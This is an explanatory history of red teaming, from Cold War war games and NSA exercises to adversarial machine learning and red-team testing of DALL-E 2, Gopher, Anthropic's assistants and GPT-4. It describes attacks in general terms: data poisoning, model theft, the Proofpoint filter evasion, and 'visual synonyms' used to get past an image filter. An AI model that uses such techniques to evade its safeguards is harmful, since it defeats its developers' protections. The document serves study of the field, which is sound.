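# The origins and institutionalisation of red teaming in AI evaluation and policy

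## What red teaming is, and where it came from before AI

Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a system. The practice took shape in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies during the Cold War, and computer security specialists adopted it later. AI companies began using it between about 2018 and 2022. From 2023, governments wrote it into voluntary commitments, executive orders and laws.

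A simple example is airport security, where staff of the US Transportation Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security try to smuggle fake guns and explosives past screeners. At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch of *Red Team* in 2015, the US security scholar Micah Zenko said that testers in a recent round had got through in 67 of 70 attempts at six airports. He said the purpose of such a test is to prove that smuggling works and then to change the checkpoints.

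A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, is narrower than a red-team exercise. Engineers at Slack, the workplace-messaging company, describe it as a test of technical controls. Their red team starts from a goal, such as reaching important information, and pursues it by any means a real attacker might use, including fraudulent messages to employees. The exercise therefore also tests whether anybody notices the intrusion and how they respond. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, where a red team examines people and procedures as well as technology. Adversarial testing, the term used in the European Union's AI Act, is looser than either and covers any test that looks for inputs or conditions under which a system fails.

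Practitioners use "red teaming" in different ways. Zenko (2025), in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, applies it to workshops that question a company's merger or product launch, and explicitly excludes the work of hackers. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, used the term more broadly. Its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counted mock enemies, devil's advocates and even general advisory boards. The board grouped these together because an enterprise had set them up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. It admitted that the boundary with other management tools "is not a sharp one", and it is hard to say which serious internal reviews its definition would exclude.

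### From the devil's advocate to the Pentagon's networks

Histories of red teaming usually begin with the Roman Catholic Church. The devil's advocate was an official whose job was to argue against a candidate for sainthood by questioning the miracles and digging up damaging facts. Accounts agree on the office's function but differ by centuries on when it began: Zenko (2015), in *Red Team*, puts it in the eleventh century, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015) in the thirteenth, and a writer whom Singh and colleagues cite in the sixteenth. Zenko told The Parallax, in *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, that some cases lasted more than a hundred years as successive advocates found new objections. Pope John Paul II all but abolished the post in the early 1980s, and the number of new saints then rose steeply. The office is a precedent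 for appointing someone to disagree. Pentagon planners borrowed its name, but nobody has shown that they copied the practice from the Church.

Red teaming descends directly from the war game. At another of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* events, Zenko traced the phrase to the Soviet Red Army, the enemy that NATO planned against in the 1950s and 1960s. The earliest public use he found dates from 1963, when a columnist described an odd Pentagon exercise about the purchase of an aircraft. A red team, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called his devil's advocates, started from an end result and reasoned backwards to how the department had got there. *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, by Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, traces the colour further back, to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy.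 Both accounts could be true, since the old game's colour for the enemy would also have suited a Soviet opponent.

By the early 1960s, the red team in a war game did not always represent the Soviet Union. The Sigma games, a Pentagon series on Vietnam, assigned officials to teams representing the decision-makers of different countries. In the first game of 1964, according to the Hoover Institution, red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, blue played the United States and South Vietnam, and yellow played China. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes the red team in the 1962 game as saying that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", whereas blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. The games foreshadowed the long war of attrition that the United States went on to fight.

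In 1976 the idea moved from games to intelligence analysis. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts see the agency's classified evidence on Soviet strategic forces and write a rival assessment. Hardliners had pressed for the exercise because they thought the CIA's estimates were too mild. The best-known panel, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and known as Team B, reached the same conclusion. It got important specifics wrong, predicting perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. Pipes still held in 2003 that the panel had read Soviet nuclear strategy correctly. Its membership is harder to defend, because the panel was independent of the CIA but hardly independent of the people who wanted a harsher assessment. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, complained that it consisted entirely of people who had made careers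 of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm.

Sources disagree on whether Team B was a red team. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's summary of *Red Team*, Zenko distinguishes the two because a B team develops competing ideas from the policymaker's own side, while a red team thinks as the enemy would. But the Defense Science Board listed "team B" as one kind of red teaming, and when an interviewer suggested Team B as a historical case of red teaming, Zenko agreed and called it a prominent example.

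Engineers had a parallel tradition of tiger teams, which assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles in the 1960s. By the 1990s, the name also covered specialists whom an organisation hired to attack its own security. Pendleton and colleagues date the first red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, to the 1980s, though their source is a short trade-press history.

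Eligible Receiver 97, the exercise that brought the military and computer strands together, is much better documented. For five days in June 1997, an NSA red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba and attacked US government networks without notice. With no inside information, the attackers scouted their targets beforehand, then used hacking techniques and software that anyone could find on the internet. They gained full administrative control on more than 36 government networks, forged emails from legitimate senders, and disrupted communications between commanders. They got into the systems of US Pacific Command and, in simulation, into the power grids and emergency telephone lines of nine cities. John Hamre, who became deputy defense secretary later that year, recalled that the Pentagon received messages from "the bad guys" on its own computers. Later accounts trace US Cyber Command, which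 the Pentagon set up more than a decade afterwards, to this exercise.

### Three families of method, and what they need

Zenko sorts these activities into three families, and Singh and colleagues keep his scheme in their work on AI.

In alternative analysis, a person or team builds the strongest case for a different reading of the evidence. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a unit to do this, the Red Cell. It began with six or seven analysts, none of them an expert on terrorism, and Tenet told them to annoy senior officials. Zenko prefers non-specialists because specialists are the least likely to see another way of framing their subject. A paper on a problem that does not yet worry the White House goes unread, so the CIA learned to time Red Cell papers to the president's calendar.

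In a simulation, participants act out a hypothetical situation. Before the 2015 New York marathon, the city's police gathered 40 or 50 officials and gave them invented emergencies, such as a drone over a bridge or a hundred runners suddenly fainting and vomiting. Officers who had guarded the race for years learned that its organisers kept alternative finish lines. In a related technique, the pre-mortem, participants assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. Simulations need a red side that is free to win. In Millennium Challenge, a large US exercise in 2002, the organisers had promised the opposing force some free play. The force's commander protested afterwards, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the event had been more a demonstration than an experiment. The board also warned of mirror-imaging, in which players assume the enemy thinks as they do.

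A vulnerability probe is a real attempt to get in, like the airport tests or Eligible Receiver. One of the intruders in Zenko's book walks into offices in a shirt that reads "your company's IT guy". The tester and client first have to agree on what most needs protecting, but chief executives often cannot say what that is. The client must then resist making the test easy to pass. Zenko complains that many penetration tests are so narrow that they are pointless, and that staff sometimes receive warnings about fraudulent email just before the testers arrive. The client also should not sack a guard who held the door open for an intruder, because the fault lies with the whole organisation.

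All three depend on independence from the body under test. As Zenko puts it in the extract accompanying WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015), "You cannot grade your own homework". His worst example is the CIA's interrogation programme after 2001. The officers who ran the programme and contractors with a financial interest in continuing it judged whether torture worked, and they found it highly effective. The Defense Science Board saw some red teams fail because the bureaucracy had captured them, but others failed because they were so far from decisions that they became "just another sideline critic". The Board's model was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in US missile submarines since the early 1970s. That team had stable funding, access to the details of the submarine programme and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the programme's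 management who had the power to order changes.

This last condition, a sponsor who acts on the result, fails most often. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners and reported each success to its superiors. The agency could send an airline a letter or impose a small fine, which arbitration then cut to almost nothing. The red team's head, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower after 11 September 2001, and the government office that handles such complaints agreed with him. Zenko concedes that a better response might not have prevented the attacks. A missile-defence programme shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Teams of about six young officers and officials, with recent engineering degrees and no access to classified information, designed ways to defeat US missile defences, and several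 of their devices worked in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether their work had much effect on the programme.

Begley's review of *Red Team* lists six best practices that Zenko drew from his interviews, from "the boss must buy in" to a warning against red teaming too much, because it is stressful and disruptive. The practices are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin, since they rest on practitioners' considered opinions, which are useful but don't measure results. Zenko himself says that consultants tell only stories of success and that nobody can demonstrate that a red team averted an attack.

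### How hackers became paid testers

Many of the people who now probe computer systems for a living came from the hacker community, which governments and the press treated as criminal in the 1980s. Singh and colleagues base their account largely on a history by Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman. "White hat" hackers worked openly with companies and governments to strengthen security. "Black hats" avoided such ties and traded techniques for breaking in. By the late 1990s, a third group, the "grey hats", stood between the two. They published flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which put pressure on companies to repair them and let hackers present themselves as whistleblowers. In 1998, the US Senate invited a hacker collective, L0pht, to testify on the need for stronger security. One of its members, known as Mudge, later became a senior official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,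 and then joined Google.

Not every hacker followed him into a salaried job. Some set up consultancies, some turned to fraud, and some combined legitimate work with illegal work.

Changes in the software business then created demand for outside testers. From the mid-2000s, web companies released products early and revised them continually, a practice known as "perpetual beta". In-house testers had less time to examine a product before launch, so companies came to rely on users and independent researchers to report problems. By the early 2010s, Google, Facebook and others were running bug bounties, standing offers of payment for anyone who reports a security flaw. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens note that until then most companies and agencies were far more likely to threaten a hacker than to reward one. They add that bounty hunters have no job security and that the company decides what a finding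 is worth. By the time AI developers needed testers, private firms were already paying outsiders to attack their products, and governments had a tradition of doing the same to themselves. Some scholars see these two origins as the explanation for AI red teaming.

### Terms for AI, and the signs of institutionalisation

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers usually then give the model alignment training, which often uses human ratings of replies and is meant to make the model follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what risks it found.

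Institutionalisation is the process by which an optional practice becomes expected. An official text defines the practice, an organisation funds permanent jobs for it, a school teaches it, and eventually a rule requires someone to do it or report the results. Military red teaming acquired most of these features. The Defense Science Board drafted a memorandum for the defense secretary to sign and asked for a guide to best practice. The Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where officers could take red-team courses of two, nine or sixteen weeks.

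None of this guarantees that the testing does any good. The board itself expected more from a change in culture than from "attempts to institutionalize red teaming or putting someone in charge". Zenko saw this danger in the CIA's Red Cell, whose readers grew used to its dissent. For years, the findings of the FAA's red team changed almost nothing, even though the team had a head, a staff and a reporting line.

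## First uses on machine learning, 2018 to 2021

Academic researchers were attacking machine-learning models years before any company set up a team to do so. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, dates the researchers' warnings to 2002. He recalls that industry responded "with a shrug" to one of their best-known results, in which an image classifier mistook a picture of a panda for a gibbon. Security staff had some reason to be unconcerned, because much of the research assumed attackers unlike any they had met.

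### How to attack a model

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its own rules from examples, so an attacker can target either the examples or the finished rules. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. To steal a model, an attacker sends it many inputs and trains a copy on the answers. Other attacks recover private information from the training data, or establish whether it included a particular person's record. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model go wrong, such as the altered panda image or a spam email worded to get past a filter.

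Research on defences concentrated on pictures like the panda. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent papers that assumed much the same contest. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x, whose correct label is y, and may add a change δ to its pixels. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, must stay within a small limit ε. Subject to that limit, the attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error, L, as large as possible:

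maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attackers usually search by calculating the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error. This normally requires full access to the model's internals, which researchers call a white-box setting. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results.

Gilmer and his co-authors, most of them at Google, doubted that real attackers followed these rules. They looked for a product that an attacker would need an invisible change to fool, and found no compelling case. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car would misread, but anyone who wants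 to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, likewise treats the contest as a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". Members of AI Village, a group that runs machine-learning events at the DEF CON hacker convention, often complained that academic papers assumed attackers who did not exist in the real world, according to the group's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of its organisers.

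Later evidence mostly supports the critics. A red team that simply copied the academic contest would not have been imitating real attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a system that detects intruders in computer networks. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, did report a cruder kind of attack, semi-automated fraud against working systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that attacks on models were less common than ordinary security incidents.

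### The 2018 proposal

In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counter-terrorism met in Oxford for a workshop on "bad actor risks". A year later, 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, civil-society groups and a security firm published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report based largely on the discussions. It describes how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI, or attack other people's AI systems, within about five years.

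"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously. The field should borrow proven methods from areas such as computer security, and it should bring more kinds of people into the discussion. Red teaming was the paper's example of a method worth borrowing, and the workshop's participants thought it "clearly valuable". The paper called for AI developers to use it extensively, especially in critical systems, and to look for safety problems as well as security holes.

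In a more tentative appendix, Brundage and his co-authors suggested two promising subjects for red teams, cyberattacks that use AI and attacks on machine-learning models. They wrote that the systematic stress-testing of real systems "has only just begun" and listed seven open questions. They asked what past red teams could teach, and whether any exercise could find most of the serious flaws in a system with so many points of attack. They also asked who should run the tests and what would motivate them, and which skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them. Other questions were how to get organisations to act on the lessons, a problem already seen when the FAA ignored the airport testers, and how to share those lessons with others at risk without helping criminals. The last was whether the method would work against physical and political threats. The case for red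 teaming AI thus began as an expert judgement based on an untested analogy with computer security.

### Company teams and a shared catalogue

Microsoft dates its AI red team to the same year, 2018. Siva Kumar has given conflicting accounts of whether it was the first. In his SC Media column, he calls it the industry's first red team focused on AI. But Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that Facebook had the first such team and that the practice was unexplored elsewhere. According to the AI Village organiser, Microsoft hired Hyrum Anderson, one of the 2018 report's 26 authors, to lead its team in 2020. A few people may well have started the work in 2018 and become a recognised team later, but the 2018 date comes from the company's own later accounts.

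The Microsoft paper is better evidence of how little other organisations were doing. For the paper, researchers interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including large corporations, small firms and government bodies. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were fraudulent emails and malicious software, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". A large majority of organisations lacked the right tools, though the paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another. Ten organisations said that poisoning would hurt them most, six chose theft of the model, and two chose adversarial examples, the subject of the defence papers. The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards finance,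 health care and cybersecurity, where people think about attackers as part of their work, so other organisations were probably no better prepared.

Siva Kumar and his co-authors wanted machine learning to have the standard resources of computer security: red teams to judge how likely an attack was, a public register of flaws and a searchable catalogue of techniques. Within weeks, the register received what the AI Village organiser calls the world's first entry for machine learning.

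Nick Landers and Will Pearce had found the flaw in 2019 in an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into message headers. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry by the US standards agency NIST, explains that someone who collected enough of these scores could train a copycat model, learn from it what the filter favoured, and write emails that would get better scores. The attack combined model theft with evasion and did not need access to the original model's internals. Sources differ on whether the first such vulnerability dates from 2019 or 2020 because NIST published the entry on 30 March 2020.

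In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and said that the score in question helped to detect spam, not viruses. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted to each recipient and that this technique could not copy. Still, the company accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product. Landers and Pearce had attacked a commercial product using information available to an outsider, which most of the academic literature had not done.

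In October 2020, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft and 11 other organisations. The matrix was a machine-learning counterpart to MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used list of real hackers' methods, and later became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to the description that Singh and colleagues quote, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams. An entry therefore does not prove that a criminal has used the technique. For example, the catalogue includes the Proofpoint case, which was the work of researchers.

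By 2021 AI red teaming had spread. Polyakov's conference talk that year, *Practical AI Red Teaming*, listed Bosch, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the US Department of Defense among the organisations with AI red teams. The list also included his own company, Adversa.AI, which had a commercial interest in this growing market. But Polyakov acknowledged on another slide that, after more than 4,000 research papers, there was "no clear understanding of real-world risks beyond research".

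### Red teaming as evidence of good conduct

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the fullest early argument for AI red teaming, starting from a problem of trust. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but the principles were not binding and outsiders had no good way to check whether a company was keeping to them, so critics spoke of "ethics washing". The paper compared the situation with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical checks behind it, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough.

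The 59 contributors, several of whom had also worked on the 2018 report, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims". These were falsifiable statements for which people could produce evidence and arguments, though not necessarily mathematical proof. A regulator or customer should be able to judge, for example, how likely it was that a translation system protected private documents as its maker promised.

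They proposed ten ways of supplying such evidence and sorted them into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Red teaming can be highly technical, but they classed it as institutional because that group covers processes that shape AI developers' incentives, make their behaviour more visible or hold them to account. People are ultimately responsible for what a system does, and a company that pays a team to attack its own product gives some evidence that it takes misuse seriously. The other institutional mechanisms were third-party audits, payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents.

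The report defines a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", whether the target is a plan, an organisation or a piece of technology. Such exercises are "often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" whose members "seek to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". Singh and colleagues rely on this definition, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used very similar wording.

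Red teams were meant to deal with "unknown unknowns", the risks that a developer has not thought to look for. The contributors argued that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. They recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and share tools and good practice. They also suggested a professional community of red teamers from several companies, which would spread the cost, let smaller firms benefit and notice attacks that worked on all the companies' systems.

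They conceded that few developers had the necessary expertise, that good practice was at an early stage, and that existing red teaming methods were not adequate for AI. They also acknowledged that companies in competitive fields such as self-driving cars would hesitate to let rivals' staff see their secrets, and that a shared red teaming community might settle on one style of attack and give everybody "a false sense of security" about other styles. They cautioned that the existence of a red team should raise trust only to the extent that its methods work and the company can show that it uses them.

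That last condition exposes a gap in the proposal, which asks companies to share their methods but not to publish what their red teams find. An outsider who knows only that a team exists is in much the same position as one who has read a list of ethical principles. Zenko's rule against grading one's own homework applies to companies that judge their own red teaming. Third-party auditing was a partial answer, since an independent auditor could judge the quality of that work, but Brundage and his co-authors proposed only a task force to study how to organise and pay for such audits.

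### From security flaws to harmful output

In the same report, Brundage and colleagues proposed bounties for finding bias, like those that software companies already paid for security flaws. Their discussion of red teaming dealt mainly with safety and security, which they attributed to their own expertise. Journalists and civil-society groups had done much of the work of exposing biased systems, but outsiders had little incentive to report such problems to the developer and no formal channel for doing so. It might make sense for a company to pay for a report even when it had no fix, because customers could use an accurate warning. The difficulties included setting a price for different kinds of harm and avoiding rewards that encouraged the wrong work. In 2021, the AI Village hosted the first bias bounty at DEF CON, which introduced the problem of unfair output to an audience used to looking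 for security flaws.

The boundary between the two kinds of problem had never been clear. Several of the organisations that Microsoft interviewed in 2020 may have feared poisoning because of Tay, a chatbot that the company suspended in 2016. The interviewers classed the Tay incident as a poisoning attack, but the damage people remembered was what the chatbot said. The interviewers still limited their study to failures caused by malicious attackers.

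Microsoft's work on AI security and on accidental harms from AI began in separate groups, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 feature on the company's website. In 2018, Siva Kumar took the traditional approach of recruiting cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers who were studying whether AI systems could do harm without an attacker, because of faults that developers had overlooked in training. The groups later merged, and the team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national-security specialist. The combined team looked for offensive, biased and false output as well as ways to break in, and its members sometimes acted as ordinary users rather than attackers.

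Ray does not date the merger, and the team in 2018 may have differed considerably from the later one. Siva Kumar dates the decisive break to 2022, when his team got access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before the public release of ChatGPT. He writes that "we had to start all over again", because the tools, procedures and list of failures the team had built since 2018 did not work on the new model.

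## Red teaming becomes a test method for language models, 2022 to 2023

Before 2022, most research on attacking AI concerned models that classify images or emails, whose mistakes are easy to see. A language model, by contrast, can produce any text, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. Developers cannot list every harmful reply in advance, so they have to use people or programs to look for them.

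During 2022, researchers at AI companies turned this search into a cycle. Testers talk with the model and try to get replies that it should not give. A person or a second program scores those replies. The developer trains the model on the results so that it produces fewer bad replies, and the testers start again on the new version. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". The definition that Brundage and colleagues published two years earlier included only the search for flaws.

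The addition probably helped the method to spread. The FAA's testers wrote reports that their superiors could ignore. Testers of a language model produce training data, which engineers can use to improve the product even if no manager reads a report. But this also makes the testers part of the production process, so it is harder to treat their results as an outside check.

### One model questions another

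In February 2022, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind automated red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that the expense of paying people to write test questions limited the number and variety of questions. They cited Tay as a warning, because Microsoft had prepared the chatbot for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one.

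The method uses three models. A tester model writes a question, the target chatbot replies, and a classifier uses both to estimate the probability that the reply is offensive. The tester and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had trained on conversations in which paid workers provoked chatbots.

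In the simplest version, the researchers had the tester continue a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. About 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that human testers had written for an earlier data set. Many of the chatbot's offensive replies were therefore to innocent questions that an ordinary user might ask.

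To raise the rate, the researchers trained the tester by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce results that earn a higher reward. The reward rose with r(x, y), and a penalty limited how far the tester drifted from its original way of writing. With the penalty at its weakest, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but the tester relied on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The untrained tester provoked fewer offensive replies but gave a better picture of the range of the chatbot's faults.

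Automated testing also found failures that people had missed. Perez and his co-authors listed the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them did not occur in the data from human testers. Some faults could be traced to Gopher's training text, where one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times, so a developer could delete it before training the next model. The researchers also found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training text. The chatbot gave out a number 3,206 times in 100,000 replies to questions about telephone numbers. Some numbers belonged to real people, and others were for suicide helplines, which the chatbot offered in the wrong context.

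The weak point is the classifier, because a person can check the replies it flags and discard the harmless ones, but harmful replies that it misses are not counted. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that if no question draws a harmful reply, a developer has evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", meaning for questions like those the tester asked. They recommended automated testing as a complement to human testers.

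### Invited experts and a limited release

Before releasing DALL-E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into images, OpenAI had outside experts look for flaws. It invited 23 researchers in February 2022, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main recommendations was to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI followed it and opened the April preview to about 400 people, including employees, board members and selected academics and artists, for non-commercial use only. By contrast, the company had let approved businesses use GPT-3, an earlier language model, while scholars were still examining it for bias.

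OpenAI published a system card, *Risks and Limitations*, with the preview. It was co-written by Miles Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, who had been lead author of the 2018 and 2020 reports urging AI developers to adopt red teaming. His role is one reason OpenAI's red teaming so closely resembled what those reports had proposed.

Machine Learning Times reported that the testers found the program's pictures of people could be too biased for public release. They also got past the filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filter before the preview, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Other faults were harder to fix. When the company removed sexual pictures from the training data, partly to avoid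 harming women, the model produced fewer pictures of women overall.

OpenAI had restricted the release on the testers' advice, but it soon loosened the restriction. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), dated 18 May, reported that users had generated more than 3 million images and that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. The company credited early users with helping to improve its filters, so users had taken over some of the red team's work. Brundage told Vox that some of the company's researchers had been keen to release the program because they saw competitors catching up.

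### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and his co-authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Later in 2022 they published the largest experiment with human testers until then. They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, people in the United States who do small paid tasks online. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

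Each worker wrote a short plan and then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The instructions did not define "harmful". At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers assigned the models at random, and the workers did not know which one they had.

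The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. A plain language model served as the baseline. The second type received 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The other two types used a preference model, a program that scores replies for harmlessness, which Anthropic trained on the crowdworkers' own choices. In rejection sampling, the assistant wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, Anthropic trained the assistant itself to write replies that scored well. The training data came from the workers' 17,739 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter assistant with sample conversations, and workers then attacked the improved models.

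Rejection sampling gave the best protection at every model size, though largely because the models using it evaded questions. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no clear change with size. The sample conversations made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers because the technique had done well in their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that live opponents are more adversarial than a list. This was a strong argument for red teaming, since the fixed list had made a weak safeguard look effective.

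The finding about size is uncertain. It appears in the harmlessness scores but not in the workers' own ratings of their success, which showed no clear trend. The scores came from a preference model, and reinforcement learning trains an assistant to score well on that kind of model. Larger assistants may therefore have become safer, or they may have become better at getting high scores. Anthropic also trained larger assistants with larger preference models, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

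Human judges were not a firm standard either. The researchers took 1,000 of the conversations and had three reviewers rate each one for success. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guesswork would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On the five-point scale, kappa between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement. On average, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but different judges would have produced a different figure.

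The attacks were also less varied than one would expect from their number. About 50 workers produced some 80% of them, and a few, who earned more by finishing faster, reused one template with a few words changed. Nobody tried to make the models write malicious code, although the training data included Python code. Anthropic's staff found a successful class of role-play attacks that was missing from the published collection. When a worker asked for instructions that required knowledge of chemistry or weapons, the researchers did not know whether that worker could tell if the answer was correct.

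Anthropic released the data even though someone could use it to train a more harmful model. Companies have reasons to keep such results private, because the material is offensive and may embarrass them. Ganguli and his co-authors called for a wider community to agree on who should do the testing, how to protect the testers and what counts as success. Their call later influenced plans for the public exercise at DEF CON.

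### What an attack success rate measures

Reports of red teaming often summarise the results as a single number, the attack success rate. An invented example shows how much this number depends on the test. A company writes 100 requests that its chatbot should refuse. Testers try to get a harmful answer to each one, three raters read the answers, and the success rate is the share of requests for which the testers succeed. The chatbot stays the same throughout.

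| Testers | Tries per request | Raters who must call the answer harmful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1 | All three | 1% |
| Volunteers | 1 | At least two | 3% |
| Volunteers | 1 | At least one | 8% |
| Volunteers | 10 | At least two | 26% |
| Specialists | 1 | At least two | 12% |
| Specialists | 10 | At least two | 72% |

The figures for ten tries follow from those for one. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

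1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the volunteers, p is 0.03, so the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which real tries are not. Some requests fail however often a tester repeats them, which lowers the result, while a tester who learns from each refusal raises it. Still, a company that wanted a reassuring figure could publish 1% and a critic could publish 72% without either falsifying anything.

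A test that finds no harmful answers also has limits. If the true success rate were 1%, testers would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. By the usual 95% confidence standard, a company whose testers fail in all 300 tries can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. If users made a million similar attempts, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 harmful answers.

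Even this calculation holds only if users attack the way the testers did. Anthropic's crowdworkers never asked for malicious code, so their success rate did not cover such requests. Later critics used this point to argue that such testing cannot give guarantees. A low success rate is most useful for comparing two versions of a model using the same testers, time limit and scoring rule.

### GPT-4 and the commercial launch

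OpenAI made expert red teaming part of the launch of GPT-4, a major commercial product. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside testers that month. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, reports that more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and health care. They tested the model in several rounds, starting with an early version that had few safeguards and moving to later versions with more.

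Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. On those figures, all the outside testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours and cost at most about $200,000 in fees. That is very little for a product of this importance, although it excludes work by OpenAI's own staff.

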